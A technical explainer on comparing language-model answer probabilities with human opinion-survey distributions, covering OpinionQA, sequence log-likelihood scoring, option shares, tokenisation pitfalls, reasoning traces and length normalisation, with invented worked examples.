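# Comparing language models with human survey answers: likelihood scoring, mean scores and correlation

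## What is being compared, and why

Opinion surveys put the same fixed questions to many people and count the answers. Researchers now also put those questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, so a researcher can look up the model's probability for every answer on the questionnaire, including answers it would never print, and compare those probabilities with the survey percentages. One way to summarize the comparison across hundreds of questions is to calculate an average score per question for the model and for the people, then correlate the two sets of averages.

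### The survey side

A survey item is one question and its fixed set of answer options. The options affect what the item measures. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of respondents chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it was on the list of options, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. A model given different options from the ones people saw is therefore, in effect, answering a different item.

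Many items use an ordinal scale, whose options have an order but may not be evenly spaced. On the scale "excellent, good, only fair, poor", for example, the step from excellent to good may differ in size from the step from only fair to poor. Pew Research Center generally keeps such options in order because this helps respondents place themselves on the scale, though on some questions it reverses the order for half the sample.

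The example throughout is the survey item "The government should do more to reduce differences in income", with the options strongly agree, agree, disagree and strongly disagree. Agree-disagree items are very common, but they are prone to acquiescence bias, in which some respondents, more often the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with a statement whatever it says.

The human distribution of an item is the share of valid responses that falls on each option. In an invented example, 20% of respondents strongly agree with the income statement, 40% agree, 25% disagree and 15% strongly disagree. Surveys usually weight respondents so that people from groups that rarely reply count for more. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives each respondent *h* a weight *w_h*, with all weights adding up to one, and defines an option's share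 as the total weight of the people who chose it. The result is still an estimate. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) point out that non-response and measurement error affect even a well-drawn probability sample, and they want any human benchmark to be reported with its population, weighting and precision.

### The model side

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text before it. This is called the next-token probability. A token is a word or part of a word, and the German word *Energieinhalt* is split into three. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

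To write a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can draw the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). Either way, the reader sees only the chosen token, not the probabilities. For the income item, one model might put 0.95 on "agree" while another puts 0.40 there and spreads the rest over the other three options. Under greedy decoding, both print "agree" every time. Similarly, in a worked example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut as "Art", and only the probabilities show that "Art" had about 97% and "Sports" a little over 1%.

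Another way to estimate a model's answer probabilities is to ask the same question many times and count the replies, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which scores statements by their token probabilities, notes that repeated sampling is less efficient than reading the probabilities in a single pass. Neither method supplies variety that the model's distribution lacks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced two different destinations, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 35. The percentages a model writes on request are a different quantity from the probabilities that govern its replies, and the two can differ greatly.

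### Five steps from probabilities to a correlation

For the income item, again with invented figures, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Score: the researcher computes the probability the model gives to each candidate answer after the prompt, say 0.08 for "strongly agree", 0.48 for "agree", 0.20 for "disagree" and 0.04 for "strongly disagree".
2. Normalise: these add up to 0.80, since the model could also have continued in some other way, and dividing each by 0.80 gives option shares of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05.
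3. Code: each option receives a number, here from 4 for "strongly agree" down to 1 for "strongly disagree".
4. Average: weighting the numbers by the shares gives a mean score of 2.75 for the model and, from the human distribution above, 2.65 for people.
5. Correlate: after repeating this for every item, the researcher computes the correlation between the model's mean scores and the human ones, the item-mean correlation.

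The 0.60 in the second step is the probability that one piece of text follows another, according to a model trained on the writing of a great many people and, in most cases, trained further to behave as a helpful assistant. It is not the share of respondents who agree, since there are no respondents, and running the model again adds none. Hou and Wang point out that repeated generation gives a more precise measure of how the model responds but does not reduce the difference between its responses and those of humans. They class a set of answer shares taken straight from a model as an aggregate prediction, which is closer to a forecast than to a set of interviews.

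A model's written answers can be very different from those of a sample of people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one example from each of a series of categories and compared their answers with people's first responses. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers in its category and 31% of the people's. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people said orange, which appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Asking a model to answer as many different people does not necessarily bring its answers closer to those of a real sample. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered Pew questions as a pool of invented Americans, each with their own description. On three of five questions, 97 to 100% of them gave the same answer.

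### Three questions asked of the same numbers

A table of option shares and human percentages can serve three inquiries, and evidence good enough for one may be worthless for another.

Some researchers want to know what the model tends to say. They study the model itself and use human figures at most as a point of reference. Ye and colleagues, who review this kind of work, treat the results as regular patterns in a model's output and make no claim about an inner state behind them. To show that the patterns are regular, researchers need evidence that the share of each answer stays similar when the wording or the order of the options changes, and that the model shows similar leanings when it writes freely. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their own study that multiple-choice results might not carry over to open conversation, which is how people mostly use these models.

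Others want to predict how a population will answer. For that, the survey must not have been in the model's training data, and the prediction has to beat a simpler method that uses the same information. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) meets both conditions. Its test set, drawn from newly released opinion surveys, contained 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, and the task was to predict whether each group was above or below the national figure. The study's own model got 84.3% right. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which gave their estimates as whole percentages, got between 79.3% and 82.9%. An ordinary statistical model built on demographics got 76.8%, so most of the accuracy was achievable without a language model, which the 84.3% alone would not show. The study's model improved on the statistical model by 7.5 percentage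 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12.4.

Even a good result of this kind covers only the setting where it was checked. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice they call "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in one study and then use it where no human data exist. They argue that such a match cannot rule out systematic bias in the new setting, so it may be enough for exploring ideas but not for confirming a hypothesis about people.

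A model can also predict survey results more accurately than its own answers reproduce them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested each model in two ways on 59 Pew items about the economy. In one, the model answered repeatedly like a person in an interview, and a second model sorted the replies into the answer options. In the other, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The paper measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model with assistant training, the interview replies had an error of 0.427, worse than the 0.271 from spreading the answers evenly over the four options. Its estimated percentages had an error of 0.185. A poor match between option shares and human percentages is therefore weak evidence that a model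 has little information about public opinion.

The remaining question is whose opinions the model's answers resemble. To answer it, the researcher needs separate distributions for several groups on the same items, and some idea of how far apart the groups are. A distance of 0.2 between a model and the public is hard to interpret without knowing whether Democrats and Republicans are 0.1 or 0.4 apart.

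### OpinionQA and its successors

The usual method for comparing language models with human survey answers comes from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues published in March 2023. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of US respondents. The team tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt contained a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". The team then read the log-probability of each letter as the next token.

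One of their examples asks how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence, with a prompt that tells OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to answer as a Democrat. The model assigned a log probability of −0.6 to the letter for "a great deal", −0.8 to "a fair amount", −13.4 to "not too much" and −14.8 to "not at all". Converted to probabilities and rescaled to add up to one, these scores become about 0.55 and 0.45 for the first two answers and less than two in a million for each of the others. The team excluded refusals from this calculation and examined them separately.

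OpinionQA follows the first three of the five steps, but instead of correlating mean scores it measures how far each model's distribution of answers is from the human one. It numbers the options in order and counts a miss by three options as worse than a miss by one. Later studies use a variety of measures, including the item-mean correlation. OpinionQA compared the models with Pew's respondents as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. For most models, the gap to the public was comparable to the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Text-davinci-003 typically put a probability of more than 0.99 on a single option, and no human group comes near that level of agreement on a contested subject.

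Those models are long out of date, so the findings about them are of historical interest. The team did not regard the models as having opinions of their own. They called the dataset "a probe rather than a benchmark" because a perfect match with the American public is not obviously a goal worth pursuing.

Reading the probability of the first token remains one of the most popular techniques, but it has not done well in comparisons with alternatives. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting closed-ended answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated responses, and repeated a small part of OpinionQA. Methods that force the model to produce one of the valid options matched individual respondents best overall, while asking the model to write out a distribution gave the closest match to population groups. The study aimed to simulate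 people, so its ranking does not show which technique suits a study of the model itself. Grief-Albert and colleagues put first-token probabilities in an appendix because a model may favour an answer for its position in the list, but those results still supported their main findings.

Limited access to token probabilities has also become an obstacle. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer commercial models increasingly restrict or withhold token log-probabilities. *Population Fidelity* (2026) could use next-token probabilities for 13,904 demographic profiles on each of its open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. But in its August 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched on, none of the 20 most probable tokens that the service returned was a valid survey answer, so the paper had to score the model's written answers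 instead.

Researchers who do have access have also moved beyond scoring single letters. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which uses the multi-country World Values Survey, scores the text of each answer, such as "very important". It normalises these scores into a distribution for each item and averages over several phrasings of the question before comparing the result with the human distribution.

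## Scoring an answer by the probability of its tokens

To score the text of an answer, a researcher adds the candidate answer to the end of the prompt and looks up the probability the model gave to each of the answer's tokens. The model doesn't generate any text, and it needs to run only once per answer because it outputs a next-token distribution at every position in the text it receives.

### From token probabilities to option shares

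Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the routine in the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the testing software they maintain. Call the prompt *x* and the candidate answer *a*, with tokens *a₁* to *aₘ*. The software joins the two, drops the very last token (nothing after it needs predicting), runs the model and keeps the last *m* distributions. From each distribution it takes the log-probability of the token that comes next in the answer. The sum is the sequence log-likelihood:

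log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so exponentiating the sum gives the probability that the model's reply would begin with exactly these tokens. Sampling settings such as temperature do not affect this probability. Ding (2026), in *JET*, specifies this for a system that chooses among fixed answers in the same way.

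For the income item, a model might give "strongly" a log-probability of −2.7 after the prompt and "agree" −0.3 after "strongly", so the sequence log-likelihood of "strongly agree" is −3.0. "Strongly disagree" starts with the same token, and its second token has −1.8, for a total of −4.5. Scoring only the first token would give these two answers the same score, even though they are at opposite ends of the scale. The other two answers are single tokens here, with −1.2 for "agree" and −2.0 for "disagree".

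| Candidate answer | Sequence log-likelihood | Probability | Option share |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongly agree | −3.0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| agree | −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.606 |
| disagree | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.272 |
| strongly disagree | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Total | | 0.497 | 1.000 |

The total of the probability column, 0.497, is the option mass. Dividing each probability by it gives the option shares:

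share of option i = P(aᵢ | x) / [P(a₁ | x) + … + P(aₖ | x)], where a₁ to aₖ are now the item's *k* candidate answers

A token's probability is relative to the model's entire vocabulary, while an option's share is relative only to the listed answers. Ding gives the example of two candidates with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, which become shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Two candidates with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would have the same shares, although the first model has a 0.92 probability of writing something else. The shares also depend on which candidates the researcher includes. In the "agree" example, adding "neither agree nor disagree" with a probability of 0.10 would lower the share of "agree" from 0.606 to 0.504 without changing the model's probability for "agree".

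### Three ways of showing the options

A researcher has to decide whether the prompt lists the options and whether the candidate answers are words or labels.

The oldest format gives only the question, followed by a cue such as "Answer:", and scores the full text of each option. The prompt doesn't indicate that the reply should come from an agree-disagree scale, so the format assumes that the questionnaire's wording is a natural continuation, and about equally natural for every option. Long or unusual options score lower just because they are long or unusual, which calls for the corrections in the next section. The survey respondents also saw the options, while the model does not, so the model gets a different item from theirs. The format does suit base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, because it resembles ordinary text.

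When the prompt lists lettered or numbered options, as in OpinionQA, the researcher scores only the labels. Each label is normally one token, so a single run of the model scores them all and there is no need to correct for answer length. This method relies on the model connecting "B" with the words printed beside it. Any bias toward a particular letter or position also affects each answer's share of the probability.

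In the format that Biderman and colleagues call hybrid, the prompt lists the options and the researcher scores the full text of each one. This assumes that the model will repeat an option word for word. An option's length still affects its score, but less than in the first format, because a model that has started to copy a listed option usually gives the remaining words a high probability.

The choice of format can greatly change a model's score on exam questions. Biderman and colleagues tested five open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four options. Moving from unlisted text to letters raised Mixtral-8x7B from 56.7% to 81.3% correct and lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would achieve. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, letters scored higher than the hybrid format for Mixtral (67.1% against 59.7%) but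 lower for Falcon (25.4% against 29.1%). Falcon's letter probabilities contained almost no information about the content of the options. The models are old, but this failure is worth checking for in any small model. It would be hard to notice on an opinion item, where the letters would still produce four shares and no answer is wrong, but a few factual questions in the same format would reveal it.

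Larger recent models do well when a researcher scores the text of each answer. With this method, Ding got 85% on MMLU from Qwen3.5-27B and about 32% from the 0.8-billion-parameter model in the same family.

Survey comparisons do not aim at accuracy, so a study of wrong answers is closer to the task. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of how many students chose each option. It correlated the student percentages with model probabilities for the incorrect options only. For five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 with letter probabilities and 0.13 to 0.18 with answer-text probabilities. Letters did better, but the text condition also left the options out of the prompt and averaged the log-probabilities over tokens. The comparison does not show how the hybrid format would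 have done.

### Spaces, chat templates and spellings

Most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "agree" with a space in front and "agree" without one as different tokens. After a prompt ending in "Answer:", the natural continuation is the version with the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, the candidate answer has to start without one, and the model receives a lone space token followed by "agree". That sequence is rare in training text, where the space and the word normally form one token. The spacing can therefore sharply lower the answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the question about income differences.

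Tokenising the prompt and the answer separately may not give the same tokens as tokenising the joined text. Biderman and colleagues warn that most widely used tokenisers do not guarantee a match. Their software moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of each candidate answer, which prevents most mismatches. It is also easy to tokenise the joined text and check that a token boundary falls between the prompt and the answer.

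Chat models are trained on text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the candidate answer belongs directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the markers, the model may treat the prompt as a document to continue, and the likeliest continuation could be the next survey question. With them, the likeliest first word may be "I" or "As", the start of a full sentence or a refusal. To avoid this, Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, started the assistant's reply with "Answer:" and scored what came next. This cue raises the option mass but removes the opportunity to refuse or qualify, so the resulting shares are conditional on the model having begun to answer.

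One answer can have several written forms. "Agree" and "agree" are different strings, and a tokeniser's vocabulary usually allows the same string to be split into tokens in more than one way. A researcher who wants to count these forms as one answer has to add their probabilities, not their log-likelihoods. If "agree" has a log-likelihood of −1.2 and "Agree" has −1.6, their probabilities are 0.301 and 0.202, which add up to 0.503.

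The researcher must count the same forms for every option. If the researcher in the example included the capitalised form of "agree" but forgot it for the other three answers, the share of "agree" would rise from 0.606 to 0.719. Lin added up the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space for every option. Ding does not add up the probabilities of alternative phrasings and acknowledges that the wording of the candidates influences the result.

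### Synonyms, and what a low option mass warns of

We can add up the probabilities of an answer's capitalised forms, but nobody can list every way of agreeing with a statement. A model might reply "yes", "I think so" or "definitely", and each of these takes probability away from the listed answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and argued that it made language models look worse at multiple-choice tests than they were. In their main example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the best listed answer is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same but is not listed, so "whirlpool bath" could score below "puddle". They also reported that GPT-3 could correctly prefer "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switch to "Canada"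 when the right answer was written as "U.S. of A.".

The paper's remedy was to compare each answer's probability with how probable it is without the question. It improved accuracy on most of the tests. But a higher score did not show that synonyms had been the problem, and two years later Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, challenged the explanation. They pointed out that nobody had measured the competition directly. It has an upper limit, though, since synonyms can hold no more probability than the listed answers leave over:

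probability lost to synonyms ≤ 1 − option mass

They derived a test from this. If the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the two most probable answers, synonyms cannot have changed which answer comes first. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the gap is 0.20 and the leftover is 0.10. Even if all of the leftover belonged to paraphrases of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45.

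Wiegreffe and colleagues then applied the test to six models. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-trained models. Raising the option mass did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had no instruction training, were most accurate in the format where their option mass was lowest. So synonyms could not explain most of the errors once the options were in the prompt. The inequality holds for any model, although the models in this dispute are obsolete.

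A survey comparison needs a stricter version of it, because the comparison uses all the shares, not just the top answer. If every paraphrase were counted with the option it belongs to, an option's share could lie anywhere between its raw probability and that probability plus the leftover. In the income example, the leftover is 0.503. The share of "agree", calculated as 0.606, could be anywhere from 0.301 to 0.804, and that of "strongly disagree" anywhere from 0.011 to 0.514. With the options coded from 4 to 1 as before, the mean score is 2.78 but could be anywhere from 1.89 to 3.39. If the option mass were 0.98, the range for each share would be only 0.02 wide.

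These are worst cases, and the leftover probability may not be on paraphrases. Half the probability could be on a refusal, on "It depends", or on a formatting mark that the model puts before every answer. The quickest check is to print the most probable next tokens or let the model write a few replies. If the leftover is on "Agree" with a capital letter, the list of candidates needs improving. If it is on a chat marker missing from the prompt, the prompt needs correcting. If it is mostly on refusals, no technical fix will help, because the shares then describe how the model would answer in the minority of cases where it answers.

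A low option mass is normal when the prompt does not list the options, because the model has not been shown the expected wording. If the prompt does list them, a low option mass suggests that something is wrong. A model can have a high option mass even when its choice among the options has little to do with the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the list of options from MMLU without the question, the option mass averaged 67%. Including the question added only about three percentage points, so most of the mass was due to the list itself.

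Rescaling removes all these differences. An item with an option mass of 0.01 counts as much in the later correlation as one with 0.99, so researchers have to store and report the unrescaled total for each item. Lin kept this total to check whether the models were following the answer format.

### When one answer is the beginning of another

An option mass above 1 is always an error, usually caused by overlapping candidates. The sequence probability of "1" is the probability that the reply begins with "1", which includes replies of "10", so those replies are counted twice. The same happens with "agree" and "agree strongly".

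Suppose a model answering on a scale from 1 to 10 gives the token "1" a probability of 0.30 and the token "5" the remaining 0.70. After "1", the token "0" has a probability of 0.80, so the probability of "10" is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. Naive scoring gives the candidates a total of 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.70 = 1.24, because the 0.30 for "1" already includes the 0.24 for "10". Dividing by 1.24 hides the mistake and gives a mean of 5.0.

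The repair is to multiply each candidate's probability by the probability that the answer ends there, which for numbers means that the next token is not a digit, as Lin specifies:

P(answer is exactly a | x) = P(a | x) × P(the next token does not continue the answer | x, a)

For "1" this gives 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The probabilities of "1", "5" and "10" are now 0.06, 0.70 and 0.24, which add up to 1, and the mean is 5.96. The error was nearly a full scale point, and it arose because the answers at opposite ends of the scale, "1" and "10", both start with "1".

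The problem depends on the tokeniser. Some tokenisers store "10" as a single token, separate from "1", while others split numbers into digits, so that "1" is also the first token of "10". For verbal answers, the researcher must decide which tokens count as the end of an answer. Requiring the marker that closes the assistant's turn would exclude "agree" followed by a full stop, so punctuation and line breaks should generally count too. Using letters avoids the problem on scales with up to 26 options, but involves assumptions of its own.

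### Which models can be scored

The full procedure needs the model's probability for any token the researcher supplies, which open-weight models provide. It takes modest computation because candidates for the same item share the prompt, so the software can process it once and reuse the result. Biderman and colleagues note that single-token candidates need no extra computation. On one consumer graphics card, Ding scored all 14,042 MMLU questions with Qwen3.5-27B at 2.2 questions per second. At that speed, the 1,498 items of OpinionQA would take a little over eleven minutes.

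Even without sampling, scores can change slightly from one computer to another because of rounding. Ding ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same type of card with two different software backends, and the top answer differed on 328 of the 14,042 questions. Reusing the prompt can also cause errors. In an early version of the system, information from one candidate leaked into the scoring of the next and changed 9 of 20 test answers. Rescoring a few items with every candidate run separately, then comparing the results, exposes this kind of fault.

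At best, the interfaces of commercial models return log-probabilities for the reply the model wrote, with a short list of the most probable alternatives at each position. This can be enough to score answer letters if all of them are on the list. If a letter is missing, its probability is unknown but no higher than that of the least probable token listed. This method cannot score a longer answer that the model did not write.

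Many current models do not return log-probabilities at all. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support them and cannot run with its reasoning switched off. The two restrictions seem related, since a user in the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that none of OpenAI's reasoning models has returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to "none", but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. Users' reports are weak evidence, but OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, also warns that the available settings differ between models, especially newer reasoning models. A study that depends on log-probabilities therefore needs to start with a test request to the exact model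 version.

In October 2026 OpenAI also opened a Decisions API to all its customers, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into what OpenAI calls "typed answers". A typed answer is always one of the valid options, but unless it comes with a probability for each option, it is a single reply and not a distribution.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a passage of working, often called a trace, before their final answer. The probability of "agree" then depends on what the trace says, and the trace is a random draw. After a passage about the harms of inequality, "agree" may be nearly certain. After one about incentives to work, it may be very unlikely. Neither figure is the model's probability of agreeing with the item. That probability is an average over all the traces *r* the model could write, weighted by how probable each one is:

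P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Nobody can list all possible traces, so in practice the researcher samples *K* of them, scores every candidate after each one and takes the average:

P(a | x) ≈ [P(a | x, r₁) + … + P(a | x, rₖ)] / K

Reasoning before answering can raise the probability a model assigns to its answers without making them more accurate. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 factual questions about events after its training data ended, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With reasoning, the average length-normalised probability of the answers rose from 28% to 53%, while accuracy fell from 34% to 32%. An opinion item has no correct answer to check against, so the same rise in probability would look like a stronger opinion.

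The average across traces has to be an average of probabilities, not log-likelihoods. If "agree" has a probability of 0.90 after one trace and 0.10 after another, the estimate is 0.50. Averaging the two log-likelihoods and exponentiating would give 0.30, which does not estimate how often the model answers "agree". Rescaling to option shares has to come after the averaging, because otherwise a trace that leads to a refusal, with hardly any probability left on the listed options, would count as much as one that leads to an answer.

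The number of traces needed depends on how strongly each one determines the answer. If every trace makes one option certain, scoring the options gives the same estimate as counting the final answers. In that case, if the true probability of "agree" is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten traces and about 0.05 with a hundred. If the answer is still uncertain after the traces, scoring is more precise than counting for the same number of traces.

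Two options take less computation, but both change what the researcher measures. One is to generate a single trace per question and score all the candidates after it, as Ding's system can do. This treats the candidates equally, but the result still depends on one sampled trace. The other is to leave the reasoning block empty, as Lin did with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The scores then involve no sampling, but people seldom use such a model this way.

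Neither shortcut is available for GPT-6 Astra, nor is the average of scored options. The remaining method is to send the same item many times and count the replies. OpenAI also does not allow a custom temperature for this model, so the counts describe its answers at OpenAI's own sampling settings. Their standard errors are those of the extreme case above.

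## Correcting for answer length and for answers that are likely anyway

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so adding tokens to an answer can only lower its log-likelihood or leave it unchanged. Biderman and colleagues warn that choosing the answer with the highest sum may therefore often mean choosing the shortest one. The usual corrections are to divide the sum by the answer's length or to subtract the score the same answer gets without the question. Both come from multiple-choice tests, where only the top answer counts, and in survey comparisons they have side effects that would not show up in a test of accuracy.

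### How much a longer answer loses

In the income example, "strongly agree" has a sequence log-likelihood of −3.0 and "agree" has −1.2. The extra token accounts for little of the difference, since "strongly" contributes −2.7 of the −3.0 and the second token only −0.3. The model rarely starts an answer with "strongly", and a survey researcher wants to keep that information. The second token of "strongly disagree" contributes more, −1.8, mostly because the model is much more likely to continue with "agree" after "strongly", not because the answer is longer.

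The sum therefore needs no correction as a measure of what the model would write. The case for correcting it is strongest when the prompt does not list the options, because a long option then loses probability to other phrasings at every word. "The government should have no role in this" can score far below "yes" even if most of what the model would write means the same as the longer answer.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

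The simplest correction divides the sequence log-likelihood by the answer's number of tokens, *m*:

per-token score = log P(a | x) / m

Exponentiating this score gives the *m*-th root of the answer's probability, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Ye and colleagues wrote the rule in this form in *LUMOS*, so it was still in use in October 2026. It needs no extra run of the model. In the income example, the four answers have 2, 1, 1 and 2 tokens:

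| Candidate answer | Tokens | Sum | Per token | Share from sum | Share from per-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly agree | 2 | −3.0 | −1.50 | 0.100 | 0.292 |
| agree | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 | 0.606 | 0.394 |
| disagree | 1 | −2.0 | −2.00 | 0.272 | 0.177 |
| strongly disagree | 2 | −4.5 | −2.25 | 0.022 | 0.138 |

A researcher who looked only at the mean scores would hardly notice this change. With the options scored from 4 to 1, the mean moves from 2.78 to 2.84. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, rises from 0.64 to 1.00, and the combined share of the two "strongly" answers rises from 12% to 43%.

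The correction is far too large here. The second token of "strongly agree" lowered the score by 0.3, but dividing the total by two raises it by 1.5, because this also halves the −2.7 for "strongly". Dividing by length does not separate the effect of length on a low score from the effect of the model's preference.

The results are also no longer the model's probabilities. The figure for "strongly agree", 0.223, is the square root of that answer's probability and is not the probability of any output. Suppose a different tokeniser splits "disagree" into "dis" and "agree", while the model gives every complete answer the same probability as before. "Disagree" now has a per-token score of −1.0 and "strongly disagree" has −1.5. The exponentiated scores add up to 1.12, which is impossible for the probabilities of four mutually exclusive answers. "Disagree" becomes the leading answer with a share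 of 0.33, and the change of tokeniser alone lowers the mean score to 2.47, moving it from the agreeing side of the scale's midpoint, 2.5, to the disagreeing side.

Unequal lengths also let the option mass affect the shares. Suppose the model becomes more inclined to refuse, and the probability of each of the four answers falls to a tenth of its earlier value. Ordinary option shares stay the same, because all four probabilities fall by the same factor. Under per-token scoring with the original tokeniser, the log scores of "agree" and "disagree" fall by 2.30, but those of the two-token answers fall by only 1.15. The "strongly" answers rise from 43% to 70% of the total, so the model would seem to have more extreme opinions just because it refuses more often.

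Numerical scales have the same problem. For the scale from 1 to 10 in the previous section, the corrected probabilities of "1", "5" and "10" were 0.06, 0.70 and 0.24, which gives a mean of 5.96. If "10" counts as two tokens and the others as one, per-token scoring raises the mean to 6.77. Lin used a scale from 0 to 24 and avoided this problem by rescaling the whole-sequence probabilities without dividing by length.

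### Why equal lengths do not make it harmless

If every option has the same number of tokens, *n*, the order of the answers cannot change. The shares still do:

share of option i = P(aᵢ | x)^(1/n) / [P(a₁ | x)^(1/n) + … + P(aₖ | x)^(1/n)]

This is the formula for sampling among the listed options at temperature *n*. Temperature is the number by which software divides log-probabilities before turning them back into probabilities, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. The formula applies temperature to whole answers. Generating a reply token by token at temperature *n* would give a somewhat different result, because the software would rescale at every token.

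Flattening usually pulls the mean score towards the scale's midpoint. Suppose an item has one-token options with shares of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, which give a mean of 2.75. If the model had the same preferences but each option were five tokens long, per-token scoring would change the shares to 0.22, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.19, and the mean to 2.57. Flattening can move the mean away from the midpoint when the shares have two peaks. For example, if the shares are 0.30, 0.02, 0.67 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 moves the mean from 2.61 to 2.71.

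Uniform flattening would have little effect on the item-mean correlation, since most of the means would shrink towards the middle together. But questionnaires mix short and long options, so the model will look more moderate on items with long options than on items with short ones. This difference affects the correlation even though it has nothing to do with opinions.

Flattening can also make a model look more human. The invented human distribution for the income item has a standard deviation of 0.96, much closer to the per-token 1.00 than to the uncorrected 0.64. Per-token scoring also reduces the total variation distance between model and people from 0.23 to 0.09. Compared with survey samples, models often put far too much probability on one option, so almost anything that spreads out their answers will improve the match. Per-token scoring sets a temperature that nobody chose, whereas some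 studies adjust the temperature deliberately before comparing models with people, as *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) does for exam questions. A later section covers that approach.

### Dividing by characters or bytes

The second kind of length normalisation uses the length of the written text:

per-character score = log P(a | x) / number of characters in a

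Some software counts bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, instead of characters. The two counts are the same for plain English, but in the common UTF-8 encoding an accented letter usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three. The Language Model Evaluation Harness offers the byte version as a standard metric because, according to Biderman and colleagues, the divisor then doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

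Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) were not convinced by this in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. They argue that the correction is meant to rank one model's answers to one question, and that the tokeniser is the same for all of those answers. That is fair for an exam, but a survey study that compares several models has more reason to worry about tokenisers, as the split "disagree" showed.

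Dividing by characters distorts the shares far more. "Strongly agree" has 14 characters, "agree" 5, "disagree" 8 and "strongly disagree" 17. The per-character scores are −0.214, −0.240, −0.250 and −0.265, which differ so little that the shares become 0.257, 0.251, 0.248 and 0.244. The mean is 2.52. The division removes almost all of the difference between the answers and puts "strongly agree" first. Even that ranking depends on how length is counted. Gu and colleagues include the space before an answer in its length, and with one more character per answer "strongly agree" and "agree" tie exactly.

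Measuring length in characters or in tens of characters gives the same result in an exam, because the ranking of the answers is the same. But the choice of unit changes the shares. Dividing by the number of tens of characters instead of the number of characters multiplies every score by ten, and the mean for the income item goes from 2.52 to about 2.7. No natural unit of length settles which mean is right.

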